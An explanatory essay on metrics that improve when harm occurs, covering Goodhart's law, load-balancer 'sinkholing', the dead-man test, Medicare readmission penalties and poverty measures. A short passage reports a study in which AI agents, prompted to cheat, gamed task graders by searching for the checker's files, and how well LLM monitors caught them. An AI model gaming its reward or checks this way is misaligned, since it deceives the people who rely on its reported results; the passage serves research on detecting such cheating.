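# Proxy metrics that count harm or collapse as success

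## Proxy metrics, Goodhart's law and metrics that rise with the harm

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal they cannot easily measure. For example, a school exists so that its pupils learn, but learning is hard to observe, so the school uses test scores instead. The test score is the proxy, and what the pupils know is the true goal. Anyone who changes what they do to improve the score, such as a teacher who drops music to make room for practice papers, is an optimiser. The term also covers institutions, algorithms and machine-learning training processes, because an optimiser does not need intentions, only a way to do more of whatever scores well.

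Using a proxy to guide decisions is often reasonable. People who care about health count their steps, and governments that care about welfare track gross domestic product. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that such numbers, by definition, leave out part of what matters, but that they let people make decisions when the real value is too complicated to measure.

When a proxy metric fails, the score usually improves without progress toward the goal. Some metrics fail in a worse way, because the harm they should expose improves the score. For example, if a hospital counts how many discharged patients return within a month, a patient who dies at home instead of returning lowers the count.

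### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Discussions of failed proxies usually start with a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about British monetary policy. Goodhart said that an "observed statistical regularity" tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Two quantities may have moved together for years, but when an authority pushes on one to move the other, they tend to stop moving together. The best-known version is broader and, in Neth's wording, says that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...".

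Neither version explains why a metric stops tracking its goal. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms. They write G for the true goal and M for the metric. They imagine a regulator who cannot observe G, and so keeps only the states of the world where M exceeds some threshold.

In the regressional variant, M equals G plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for luck. If luck varies as much as knowledge among pupils, and both follow a bell curve, we should expect a pupil who scores 20 points above average to be only 10 points above average in knowledge.

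The extremal variant occurs when optimisation pushes the metric to values where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may consistently read too low in winds above its design limit, so a rule that predicts storm damage from its readings fails in the strongest storms, when accurate predictions matter most.

In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, the optimiser's own intervention breaks the link between the metric (M) and the goal (G). For example, a teacher who changes the marks in the register raises M without changing G.

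The adversarial variant involves a second party with its own goals. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legend, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and local people bred cobras to collect the money.

The regressional effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is fairly benign, since in the simple model a higher score still means a higher expected G. The other variants can leave things worse than if nobody had optimised. Neth gives an example of this using a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. Suppose two things matter, happiness x and beauty y, and the true value of a state is x + y. Resources are limited, so the state must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with neither quantity below zero. A society at x = y = 3 has a true value of 6, and the best it could do is about 3.32 of each, or 6.64 in total. If it can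 measure only happiness and maximises that, it ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. Its score rises from 3 to about 4.25, while the true value falls from 6 to about 4.25.

This damage depends on the starting point. From x = y = 2, where the true value is 4, maximising happiness alone leads to the same corner, where the true value is 4.25, so the society ends slightly better off. The minimum on y limits the loss. Neth therefore doubts the broader claim that maximising a simplified proxy must eventually do harm. That doubt seems right, and it usefully corrects the popular wording of Goodhart's law, which makes it sound as if every target must fail.

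In machine learning, the same family of problems is called reward hacking. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, a program assigns a number called the reward, and training makes behaviour that earned a high reward more frequent. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in ways that defeat the reward's purpose.

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) call reward hacking pervasive in both training and deployment. They use Terminal-Wrench, a collection of recorded runs in which AI agents work on tasks by issuing computer commands. In 3,632 of the runs, an agent obtained the reward through an exploit. The telltale commands included searches for the files of the program that checks the work. The builders of the collection had prompted those agents to cheat, so the runs show that recent agents can cheat and that the checks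 let it through, but not how often agents cheat unprompted.

### When the harm itself raises the score

An ordinary proxy leaves something out. In Neth's example, the score x does not depend on beauty, y, so an optimiser would gain nothing by destroying beauty unless that freed resources. Beauty suffers only because it competes with happiness for a limited budget. Similarly, when a school cuts music for test practice, scores rise because of the extra practice, not because children have lost music.

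A metric rewards harm if its score improves when a subject moves from a healthy state to a harmed one, all else equal. The subject is the person, animal, machine or model whose condition the metric should reflect. Let h be the number of harmed subjects in a group of n, and let M(h) be the score. As h grows, M(h) gets worse if the metric is sound, stays flat if the metric does not detect the harm, and improves if the metric rewards harm. Here "improves" means rising if high scores are good and falling if low scores are good.

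The simplest way to build one by accident is to count bad events that only a working subject can produce. Suppose each healthy subject has a probability p of producing such an event during the month, and a harmed subject produces none. Then the expected rate is

M(h) = p × (1 − h/n).

With p at 20% and 100 subjects, the rate is 20% when everyone is healthy, 15% when 25 are harmed, and zero when all 100 are harmed. If the people in charge want a low rate, harming every subject gives the best possible score.

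That formula doesn't require an optimiser, so the problem differs somewhat from Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the relationship between goal and proxy to collapse. Here the relationship has the wrong sign before anyone optimises for the proxy. An accident, an epidemic or a failed disk is enough to make the numbers look better. Optimisation can then make matters much worse, because an optimiser moves towards whatever raises the score, and here harm raises it.

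A metric of this kind also produces silent failures, which leave the metric looking normal or better, so nobody who watches only the metric can see them. Silent failures also occur when a metric stays flat instead of rising with the harm, as in the Terminal-Wrench runs. After cleaning the data, Belenky and colleagues had 2,386 runs in which the agent cheated and 2,352 honest successes. The environment gave the reward in every run, so no analysis of the reward could separate the two groups. Language-model judges that read the agents' written reasoning, with the instruction to cheat removed, caught 62% of the cheats when tuned to flag 5% of honest runs by mistake. When the agents' text was blanked out, leaving only the commands and their results, the judges caught 44%.

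A metric that rises with the harm tends to make people less suspicious, because the week when things broke also has the best figures. If the metric stays flat, other evidence can still make them suspicious.

### A broken server that attracts the traffic

Load balancing in web services is a case small enough to work out in full. A large service runs on many interchangeable servers, and a load balancer decides which of them gets each request. *Load Balancing in the Datacenter*, a chapter of Google's handbook on keeping large systems running, describes a policy called Least-Loaded Round Robin. The program that sends requests counts how many of its requests each server has yet to answer. It sends the next one to the server with the lowest count, taking turns when several are tied.

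The number of open requests is a proxy for how busy a server is. The reasoning is sound, within limits. An overloaded server takes longer to answer, so its open requests pile up and new work goes to servers with spare capacity.

Now take ten servers. Nine are healthy and need 100 milliseconds (ms) to answer a request. The tenth has broken in such a way that it returns an error message after 1 ms. Queueing theory supplies the rule that the average number of open requests at a server equals the rate at which requests arrive multiplied by the time each one stays open. If the policy succeeds in keeping the number of open requests equal across servers, each server's arrival rate must be proportional to 1 divided by its response time. The broken server's share of the traffic is therefore

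(1/1) ÷ (1/1 + 9 × 1/100) = 1/1.09, or about 92%.

Suppose 10,000 requests arrive every second. Before the fault, each server handled 1,000 of them and had about 100 open at any moment. Afterwards, the broken server receives about 9,174 a second and fails every one, while the nine healthy servers share the remaining 826. Every server, including the broken one, now has about nine open requests, so the group has become much less busy by the policy's measure.

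The average response time also improves. With h broken servers out of ten, the same rule gives an average of

M(h) = 1000 ÷ (99h + 10) milliseconds,

which falls with every additional server that breaks.

| Broken servers (h) | Traffic going to broken servers | Average response time | Requests answered properly, per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 ms | 10,000 |
| 1 | 92% | 9.2 ms | 826 |
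| 2 | 96% | 4.8 ms | 385 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.0 ms | 99 |
| 10 | 100% | 1.0 ms | 0 |

An engineer whose only chart shows average response time would see the service suddenly become ten times faster. The arithmetic assumes traffic heavy enough to keep the counts of open requests well above zero. When traffic is light, most servers have no open requests, so the balancer takes turns among them and the broken one gets less than 92% of requests.

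Google's engineers learned "the hard way" that a seriously unhealthy server may start returning only errors and, because returning an error is often much faster than doing the work, receive a very large amount of traffic from the senders. They call this "sinkholing" traffic. Engineers at Amazon met the same problem. Lumigo's *Amazon Builders’ Library in focus #6*, a summary of Amazon's article on health checks, describes a "black hole", a server that fails requests quickly and attracts more of them than the healthy servers do.

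The two companies fix the problem differently. Amazon, according to Lumigo's summary, advises slowing failed requests until they take as long as the average successful one. In the example, this raises the broken server's response time from 1 ms to 100 ms and cuts its share of traffic from 92% to 10%. But 1,000 requests a second still fail, because the broken server now looks as good as a healthy one.

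Google counts recent errors as if they were open requests. If the balancer counted each error for ten seconds, for example, the broken server would appear to take ten seconds per request, and its share of requests would drop to about 0.1%. Amazon's delay keeps a failing server from attracting extra requests, while Google's count sends it fewer than a healthy server gets. Both fixes take into account whether the response was an error, which the original metric ignored.

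Other safeguards would also have missed the fault. Google describes a simple check that treats a server as unhealthy when a sender has too many requests open to it, and says 100 is a reasonable limit for most services. A server that fails in 1 ms is the least likely to reach that limit. Healthy servers with slow requests do reach it, and Google reports cases in which the check made every server in a group unreachable. AWS's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* distinguishes between checks that a server is alive, checks on the server's own condition, and checks on the other systems it depends on. A server that promptly returns errors would count as alive under the first kind of check.

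Testing might also have missed the problem because the policy handles mild faults correctly. If one of the ten servers slows to 200 ms, the policy works as intended and halves that server's traffic relative to its neighbours. At 400 ms the server gets a quarter. Every mild fault an engineer might try would confirm that the metric penalises trouble, and the metric rewards a fault only when the server stops doing the work altogether. No adversary took part, and the broken server had no goals. In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, this is an extremal failure of the kind they call a change in regime, where the metric relates to the goal differently in different regions. Here, a faster answer indicates a healthier server down to a certain response time, below which it indicates a dead one.

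### The dead-man test

Behaviour analysts, psychologists who study and change behaviour through its observable causes and consequences, have a test that would expose many such metrics before anyone used them. Ogden Lindsley, a student of B. F. Skinner who later founded a method of instruction called precision teaching, devised this "dead-man test" to decide what counts as behaviour. Training slides from Penn State (2015) give the rule that if a dead person can do something, it is not behaviour. Their examples of things a dead person can do include "not listening" and "not looking".

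Teachers ask the same question about the goals they set for pupils. *The Dead Man's Test* (2012), a blog post prompted by a colleague's plan for a real student, warns against goals such as "will not tantrum during transitions" and "will sit quietly during story time", which a dead pupil would meet. A terrified or sedated child also sits quietly, and meets the second goal as well as a child absorbed in the story. Death is the extreme case of the bad conditions that such a goal fails to distinguish from success, and it is useful as a test because it is clearly bad.

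For a metric, the question is whether a dead or broken subject would score as well as a living one, or better. If it would score as well, the metric doesn't detect the harm, and if it would score better, the metric rewards the harm. Answering this usually takes a minute of arithmetic and doesn't require guessing whether anyone will try to game the metric.

The test needs the words "or broken" because the load balancer's policy would pass if people asked only about a dead server. A server that has stopped responding never completes its requests, so its count of open requests climbs and the balancer sends new work elsewhere. The dangerous server is one that can still return errors, and the test reveals the problem only if someone thinks of that condition. The test is therefore only as good as the list of harms people try it on, since a metric that passes for one kind of harm may still reward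 another.

The best-known complaint against the test is a satirical paper co-written by the behaviour analyst Thomas Critchfield. It expressed outrage that the field had embraced the test without critical evaluation, and reported an experiment that involved watching three museum mummies for signs of behaviour. *A Thought for the Scary Season #3* (Critchfield, 2024) explains that the journal insisted on a postscript identifying the paper as satire. Several colleagues still wrote to thank Critchfield, embarrassed that they had accepted the test without experimental proof. A second satirical paper on the dead man drew complaints that it was unethical. It is a mistake to demand empirical support for the test, because it is a rule for sorting descriptions, which watching mummies could neither confirm nor refute.

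Keith Allen and Raymond Miltenberger had raised a serious objection much earlier, in "Burying the Dead Man's Test" (The ABA Newsletter, 1991). They argued that the test gives wrong answers, and asked whether driving on a straight stretch of motorway stops being behaviour just because the cruise control is on. They were replying to Richard Malott, who had used the test to reclassify a treatment procedure as punishment, which they thought merely confused students. They granted that the test was a useful heuristic. For instance, it keeps beginners from trying to "reinforce dry pants" in toilet training, since dryness is a state of the trousers and not something the child does.

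Their objection also applies to metrics. Holding still is sometimes an achievement, and a radiographer is right to want a patient to lie motionless through a long brain scan, even though a dead person could do the same. Low accident rates and low infection rates are also sensible targets that fail the test, since the dead have no accidents or infections. Rather than discarding all such metrics, it is better to keep them and add another that a dead subject could not achieve. For the child at story time, the added metric might be answering a question about the story.

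## Hospital readmission penalties and patients who die after discharge

Under the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which Congress enacted in 2010, Medicare pays hospitals less if too many of their patients come back. Medicare is the US public health insurance program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Penalizing readmissions is sensible because a patient who goes home with muddled prescriptions and no follow-up appointment may well be back within weeks. Each return costs Medicare money and exposes the patient to infections and the weakness that comes from long bed rest. But a patient who dies after discharge without returning also counts as not readmitted, so the program's metric fails the dead-man test.

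### How Medicare scores a hospital

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the rules on its page *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*. The program covers patients who were in hospital for a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease, coronary bypass surgery or a planned hip or knee replacement. An unplanned stay at the same hospital or another acute care hospital counts as a readmission if it begins within 30 days of discharge, whatever the diagnosis.

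Some hospitals treat sicker patients than others, so CMS adjusts for risk. A statistical model uses patients' characteristics, such as age and other illnesses, to estimate the share who would be readmitted if an average hospital had treated them. CMS then divides the rate it predicts for the actual hospital by this expected rate, and a ratio above 1 means the hospital has excess readmissions.

CMS began cutting payments in October 2012, by at most 1% of a hospital's base payments for inpatient care. The cap rose to 2% a year later and to 3% in October 2014. These dates come from *Mandated report* (2018), a review Congress ordered from its Medicare adviser, the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC). MedPAC expected penalties of $556 million for fiscal year 2018, or about $217,000 for the average penalised hospital. It also calculated that one excess heart failure readmission cost a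 hospital almost five times the price of the original stay.

Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*, reports that 2,334 hospitals, or 80%, have faced reduced Medicare payments under the readmissions program since 1 October 2026, up from 2,304 the year before. Most penalties are small. In the previous year, 70% of hospitals had a penalty below 1% and only 240 had one of 1% or more, according to *More hospitals to face higher readmission penalties in 2026* in Becker's Hospital Review.

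### How a death at home improves the score

CMS's method counts a patient who goes home and dies there within 30 days of discharge as not readmitted. The specification for a related Medicare measure, CMS's *30-day All-Cause Hospital Readmission measure* (2017), excludes patients who die during the original stay and patients whose insurance records stop less than 30 days after discharge. In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization*, Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) say they selected patients the same way as CMS, and they excluded people with short records only if those people were alive. Someone who died at home on day 10 therefore stays in the calculation. A draft CMS method report gives the outcome as "readmitted or not within 30 days", so that person counts as not readmitted.

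In *The Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Is Associated With Fewer Readmissions, More Deaths* (2017), the cardiologists Fonarow, Konstam and Yancy point out that deaths without hospitalisation improve the readmission metric. They argue that it therefore measures use of hospital care rather than its quality.

Statisticians call death a competing risk for readmission, meaning an event that prevents the counted event from happening. To see how much it can matter, suppose two hospitals each discharge 1,000 patients. At both, 100 patients are very sick, and 140 of the other 900 are readmitted within 30 days. At hospital A, all 100 very sick patients survive and 60 are readmitted. At hospital B, 50 of the 100 die at home, and 30 of the 50 survivors are readmitted.

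| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients discharged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Very sick patients who die at home | 0 | 50 |
| Patients readmitted | 200 | 170 |
| Readmission rate | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Readmission rate with the dead left out | 20.0% | 17.9% |
| Rate of death or readmission | 20.0% | 22.0% |

Hospital B's readmission rate is three percentage points lower than hospital A's, entirely because of deaths after discharge. Each hospital readmitted 60% of the very sick patients who survived, so B was no better at keeping people well enough to stay at home.

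Risk adjustment doesn't correct this, because the two hospitals discharged equally sick patients. Suppose the model expects 18.5% of such patients to return. Then A's ratio is about 1.08 and B's is about 0.92, so A faces a penalty and B doesn't. (CMS's model would pull both ratios somewhat towards 1, but it wouldn't swap them.)

If d of the very sick patients die at home, the readmission rate is

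R(d) = (140 + 0.6 × (100 − d)) ÷ 1,000,

which falls by 0.06 percentage points with each death. The size of the reward depends on how likely the patient was to come back. The death of someone who would certainly have stayed at home changes nothing, while the death of someone who would certainly have returned saves the hospital a full readmission. So the metric gives the largest reward for losing the patients who most needed further care.

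Excluding patients who died, as *Weekend effect in emergency hospitalizations of older adults in Hong Kong* (2026) did in its analysis of readmissions, doesn't fix the problem. In the example, B would have 170 readmissions out of 950 patients, or 17.9%, which is still lower than A's rate. The patients who died were more likely than average to return, so removing them leaves B with a group less likely to be readmitted. B would therefore still have the lower rate even if CMS dropped everyone with short records, dead or alive.

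A better repair is to use a composite outcome, which counts any of several bad events as one failure. Here the events would be death and readmission within 30 days. Hospital B then has 170 readmissions and 50 deaths, a failure rate of 22.0%, compared with 20.0% for Hospital A. Each death now raises the rate by 0.04 percentage points, because it turns a 60% chance of failure into a certainty.

### Whether the penalties caused deaths

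The example shows that deaths mathematically improve the score, but not that the penalties caused any deaths. They could have done so if, for instance, emergency doctors sent home patients who needed to be admitted, or hospitals delayed admissions until after day 30. The readmission rate would fall whether hospitals improved their care or turned sick people away, so researchers compared readmissions with death records. They still disagree about whether the penalties caused deaths.

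MedPAC found that between 2010 and 2016 the share of heart attack patients who were readmitted fell from 19.0% to 15.9%, and the share of heart failure patients from 23.6% to 21.4%. The debate is mostly about heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs, because deaths after discharge rose among these patients while readmissions fell.

Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality Outcomes*, raised the alarm. They followed 115,245 heart failure patients at 416 hospitals that took part in a clinical registry, whose records allowed detailed risk adjustment. They compared the years before the program (2006 to March 2010) with the first years of penalties (October 2012 to 2014):

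| Risk-adjusted outcome | Before the program | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 20.0% | 18.4% |
| Death within 30 days | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| Readmission within a year | 57.2% | 56.3% |
| Death within a year | 31.3% | 36.3% |

The rise from 7.2% to 8.6% is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. But the study compares one period with another, so anything else that changed for heart failure patients in those years could have caused the rise.

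Fonarow and colleagues found a similar pattern in national figures. The risk-adjusted death rate within 30 days of discharge for heart failure rose from 7.9% in 2008 to 9.2% in 2014, after a decade of decline. They estimated that 5,008 more patients died in 2014 than would have died at the 2008 rate, but acknowledged that they couldn't fully attribute these deaths to the program.

Their yearly figures also provide the best argument against their conclusion. Between 2008 and 2010, readmissions barely moved (23.5% to 23.4%), while the death rate rose from 7.9% to 8.4%, or about 0.25 points a year. Between 2010 and 2014, readmissions fell by two points, while the death rate rose from 8.4% to 9.2%, or about 0.2 points a year. If the cuts in readmissions were killing many patients, we would expect the death rate to have risen faster in the second period.

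Khera and colleagues tested for a change of pace directly. They used about 9 million Medicare stays from 2006 to 2014, some 4 million of them for heart failure, and fitted a trend line that could bend in April 2010, just after the program's announcement, and again in October 2012, when penalties began. For heart failure, the monthly changes in percentage points were:

| Period | Readmissions | Deaths after discharge |
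|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | −0.001 | +0.004 |
| Announcement to penalties | −0.085 | +0.010 |
| With penalties | −0.022 | +0.006 |

The trend in readmissions changed sharply in April 2010. The trend in deaths turned slightly upward, but chance could easily explain a change that small. A more flexible analysis put the start of the rise in deaths in 2007, before the program and before CMS began publishing hospitals' readmission rates in 2009. For heart attacks and pneumonia, the trend in deaths after discharge didn't change significantly either. Less reassuringly, deaths during the original stay had been falling for heart attack and heart failure patients, but the decline nearly stopped between the announcement and the penalties, then resumed.

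Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018) reached the opposite conclusion from much the same records in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. They studied 8.3 million hospital stays between April 2005 and March 2015, weighting the data so that patients from different periods resembled one another. They found a significant increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge for heart failure and pneumonia, but not for heart attacks. NEJM Journal Watch, a service that summarises medical research, gives the increase after the program's announcement as 0.22% (meaning percentage points). The increase came mainly from patients who died without being readmitted, and the program's metric counts those deaths as successes.

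For heart failure, the two studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. Khera and colleagues estimate that deaths rose 0.006 points a month faster after the announcement, which adds up to 0.18 points over the 30 months before penalties began (95% confidence interval about −0.06 to 0.45). The 0.22-point increase that Wadhera and colleagues report is well within that range, so it is compatible with Khera and colleagues' finding of "no evidence of harm". For pneumonia, the studies do conflict, because Khera and colleagues found that deaths rose slightly more slowly after the announcement.

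Another way to look for harm is to compare hospitals. If avoiding readmissions kills patients, the hospitals that cut readmissions most should have the worst changes in mortality. Dharmarajan and colleagues tested this in 2017 with data from 2008 to 2014, including 3 million heart failure discharges. They found that hospitals that cut heart failure readmissions more than average tended to do slightly better on deaths, with a correlation of 0.066 between the two changes. MedPAC repeated the comparison with later data and a different measure of mortality and also found a correlation of 0.066.

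This is evidence against the worst scenario, in which hospitals cut readmissions by abandoning patients on a large scale. It's weaker evidence against a small effect, because a correlation of 0.066 accounts for less than half a percent of the variation between hospitals. When a hospital's patients become sicker in ways the model misses, its readmissions and deaths both rise, which could hide a modest harm. Fonarow and colleagues add that the policy put pressure on every hospital, including those that lost money because they failed to cut readmissions. Comparing hospitals with each other can't detect harm that all of them share.

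MedPAC attributes the rise in heart failure deaths to hospitals admitting sicker people. Heart failure admissions per person fell by 14% between 2010 and 2016, probably because doctors began to treat milder cases without admitting them. After adjusting for this, MedPAC found that mortality fell for all the conditions it examined, including heart failure. It counted deaths during the stay together with deaths in the following 30 days, so that a shift in where people died wouldn't look like a change in mortality.

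That adjustment relies on the diagnoses hospitals record, and hospitals have a financial reason to record more of them. Fonarow and colleagues warned that this would make patients look sicker and the adjusted death rate look better than it was. MedPAC accepted that more thorough recording explained some of the change, but argued that much of it was real because patients in later years also used intensive care more and were less likely to go straight home to look after themselves. MedPAC had recommended readmission penalties in 2008, so it is not a neutral party, but those two indicators don't depend on how thoroughly a hospital records diagnoses.

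Hospice care complicates the dispute further. Among the patients Gupta and colleagues studied, hospice use doubled between 2010 and 2014. When they removed hospice patients, the increase in 30-day deaths was no longer statistically significant, although a smaller increase in one-year deaths remained. Someone dying of heart failure who chooses to spend the last weeks at home would probably regard another emergency admission as a failure, and in that case the metric correctly counts it as one.

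Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States*, a 2022 review, describes a study of 124,287 records of heart failure patients in which de Lancer Julnes and Choi again found fewer readmissions and significantly more deaths in the penalty years, after risk adjustment. Results for heart attack patients still differ from those for heart failure patients. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* (2019) compared actual deaths with a projection of earlier trends. Deaths after heart attacks matched the projection among white patients and were about 1.5 points below it among black patients.

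### How much competing risk can explain

Patients who die after discharge can't be readmitted, but rising deaths explain little of the fall in readmissions. Khera and colleagues estimated that between the announcement of the penalties and their introduction, heart failure readmissions fell by 0.085 percentage points a month, while deaths after discharge rose by 0.010. Even if every additional person who died would otherwise have been readmitted, deaths would explain only about 12% of the fall. If those people had the ordinary chance of readmission, about 23%, deaths would explain less than 3%.

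Competing risk can't explain the rise in deaths either. The death statistics include everyone who dies within 30 days of discharge, whether or not they were readmitted first, so fewer readmissions don't by themselves add deaths to the count. The extra deaths must have a real cause, such as sicker patients, more people choosing hospice, or worse care.

Turning patients away is not a credible explanation for all of the extra deaths. In Gupta and colleagues' data, there were 1.6 fewer readmissions and 1.4 more deaths per 100 patients. For refused readmissions to account for all of those deaths, seven out of every eight avoided readmissions would have had to save a life, but most readmissions don't save anyone from imminent death. Either the program did harm in some other way, such as by leading hospitals to divert money and attention from treatments that keep heart failure patients alive, or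 most of the increase came from something other than the program.

The smaller estimate is easier to believe. Heart failure readmissions fell by about 2.5 points between the announcement and the penalties, so a 0.22-point increase in the death rate would mean roughly one extra death for every 12 readmissions avoided. MedPAC's data suggest how this could happen. Across the conditions in the program, readmissions fell by 2.8 points between 2010 and 2016. But the share of patients who came back for any hospital care, including emergency visits and stays "under observation" without formal admission, rose by 0.3 points. Patients were returning about as often as before, but hospitals were admitting fewer of them. Most of those not admitted were presumably fine. MedPAC saw the same shift in conditions that carried no penalty, which suggests the program wasn't the main reason for it.

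The penalties seem unlikely to have caused most of the rise in heart failure deaths, because the rise began too early and the numbers don't fit. A small effect remains possible, and even that could mean many deaths. If 1.3 points correspond to 5,008 deaths in a year, as Fonarow and colleagues calculated, then 0.22 points correspond to about 850, none of which would have raised any hospital's readmission rate.

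### Rescoring New York's hospitals with deaths included

Even if the penalties caused no deaths, the metric could still be ranking hospitals wrongly. In *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint*, Glance, Li and Dick (2017) examined what would happen if Medicare removed what they called the "death bonus" from its readmission metrics. Using 344,565 admissions for heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia in New York State between 2011 and 2013, they scored about 200 hospitals on readmissions alone, then on death or readmission.

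Glance and colleagues had records only of deaths in hospital, so they couldn't study patients like those who died at home in the example above. Their death bonus arises earlier, during the original stay. If a hospital's sickest patients die during that stay, the group it discharges is healthier and fewer of them come back, whereas saving those patients sends them home frail and may increase readmissions. Glance and colleagues also counted readmissions within 7 days instead of 30, because readmissions would otherwise have greatly outnumbered in-hospital deaths in the combined score.

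They sorted hospitals into high, average and low performers according to whether the results differed significantly from the average:

| Rating on readmissions alone | High on the composite | Average on the composite | Low on the composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (15 hospitals) | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Average (164 hospitals) | 23 | 130 | 11 |
| Low (24 hospitals) | 0 | 5 | 19 |

Of the 203 hospitals in the table, 42 (about one in five) changed category. No hospital moved between the top and bottom categories. The two sets of ratings agreed much less for heart attacks alone, only slightly more than chance would predict.

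Some of this movement would probably occur even without a death bonus, because the composite counts more bad events (10.9% of patients, against 6.8% for readmissions) and hospitals differ more on it. Both make it easier for a hospital to stand out from the average, which would help explain why 34 hospitals left the average category and only 8 joined it. The 11 hospitals that moved from average to low performer are more worrying, since the readmission metric had not flagged them. Glance and colleagues expect that including deaths after discharge would widen the disagreement further.

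The composite is also flawed because it treats death and readmission as equally bad. A hospital where 3% of patients die and 5% return gets the same score as one where 5% die and 3% return. Glance and colleagues admit that these hospitals are clearly not equivalent, although readmissions alone would favour the one with more deaths. If a patient who was certain to be readmitted dies instead, the composite doesn't change, because either outcome counts as one failure. It would also count against a hospital whose dying patients chose to go home with hospice care.

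Another option is to count days out of hospital. *Cross-sectoral follow-up after hospital discharge from a geriatric ward* describes a planned trial of follow-up care for elderly patients that would report this measure alongside readmissions, partly because death distorts it less. But if days after death counted as days out of hospital, a patient who died on the way home would get a perfect score. Counting only days alive and out of hospital avoids this, and it also distinguishes a death on day 2 from a death on day 29, which the composite can't do.

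### What Medicare has changed

Medicare still penalises hospitals for readmissions, and it appears not to have changed how the program handles deaths. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* fact sheet (2026), which summarises the rules issued in July, lists a new readmission measure for sepsis but no change concerning deaths. This year's penalties are the first to draw on patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of people in Medicare.

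CMS scores deaths separately, through the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program. The program withholds 2% of each hospital's base payments and redistributes the money according to performance on measures that include deaths within 30 days among heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia patients. Defenders of this arrangement argue that the readmission rate was never meant to be used alone and that the mortality figures make up for what it misses. In the worked example, hospital B would score poorly on mortality.

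If a hospital can lose more money for a readmission than for a death, scoring the two separately makes the problem visible but doesn't remove the perverse incentive. Gupta and colleagues suspected the readmissions program of causing harm partly because Medicare's penalties for readmissions were large compared with its penalties for deaths. MedPAC judged the program favourably but discussed merging Medicare's hospital schemes into one that would balance readmissions and deaths. CMS still runs the schemes separately.

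The measure for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will start to affect payments in fiscal year 2030, after two years of confidential reports to hospitals. The team developing it for CMS set out to design it "in alignment with" the existing readmission measures, so it will probably treat deaths the same way. Patients who die can't be readmitted, so deaths can lower a hospital's readmission rate. This effect is small for planned hip and knee replacements, where about 0.2% of patients die during the stay or the following month. A much higher share of sepsis patients die, so the effect could be considerably larger in the sepsis measure.

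## Poverty rates that fall when poor people die

The simplest measure of poverty is the headcount ratio, the share of people whose income is below a poverty line. In a village of 100 people, 30 of whom are poor, the ratio is 30%. If 10 of the poor die, 20 of the remaining 90 people are poor and the ratio falls to 22.2%, although nobody has become richer. The ratio falls because the calculation no longer includes the people who died, all of whom were poor. Medicare's readmission rate differs in that it still includes patients who died at home and counts them as successes.

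Economists have long criticised the headcount ratio for a different reason. Amartya Sen pointed out in 1976 that it doesn't change when poor people lose income, since the number of poor people stays the same. In 1984 James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed a family of measures, FGT for short, that can also reflect how poor people are. If N people are alive, z is the poverty line and yᵢ is the income of person i, then

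P(α) = (1/N) × Σ ((z − yᵢ) ÷ z)^α,

where the sum covers only the poor. The fraction (z − yᵢ) ÷ z is a person's poverty gap, the share of the poverty line that the person lacks. If α is 0, every poor person counts as 1 and the formula gives the headcount ratio. If α is 1, it gives the average gap, with everyone above the line counting as zero. If α is 2, it squares the gaps, so someone living on half the poverty line counts 25 times as much as someone living on 90% of it.

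These measures all average a score over the living, so a death lowers the measure if the person's score was above the average. If P is the measure and N is the population before the death, the death of a person with score s changes the measure by (P − s) ÷ (N − 1). The headcount ratio gives each poor person a score of 1 and everyone else 0, so a poor person's death lowers the rate unless everyone is poor.

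With a higher α, the death of someone just below the line can raise the measure instead. Suppose 20 of the village's poor live on half the poverty line and the other 10 on 95% of it, so the average gap is 10.5%. If the 10 nearest the line die, the average gap rises to 11.1%. If 10 of the poorest die, it falls to 6.1%. The measures that give the most weight to the very poor therefore improve the most when those people die.

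### Keeping the dead in the count

Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, argue that a poverty rate that falls when poor people die "cannot be right in concept". They compare this flaw to a known problem with average utilitarianism, the view that a society is better if its average welfare is higher. The economist Tyler Cowen observed in 1989 that this view implies everyone below the average should die.

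Their repair is to keep the dead in the population. Someone chooses a normative lifespan L, the age that everyone ought to reach, and the measure covers everyone born in the last L years, dead or alive. In the simplest version, incomes never change, and whenever someone dies, one new person takes over that income. If people at a given income live for l years, each living person represents L/l people, rounded up, who would be alive if everyone reached age L. Suppose L is 80, the village's poor live to 40 and everyone else lives to 80. Each living poor person adds one dead person to the count, so 60 of 130 people are poor, or 46.2%. The rounding is crude, since a lifespan of 79 would also add one dead person for each living one.

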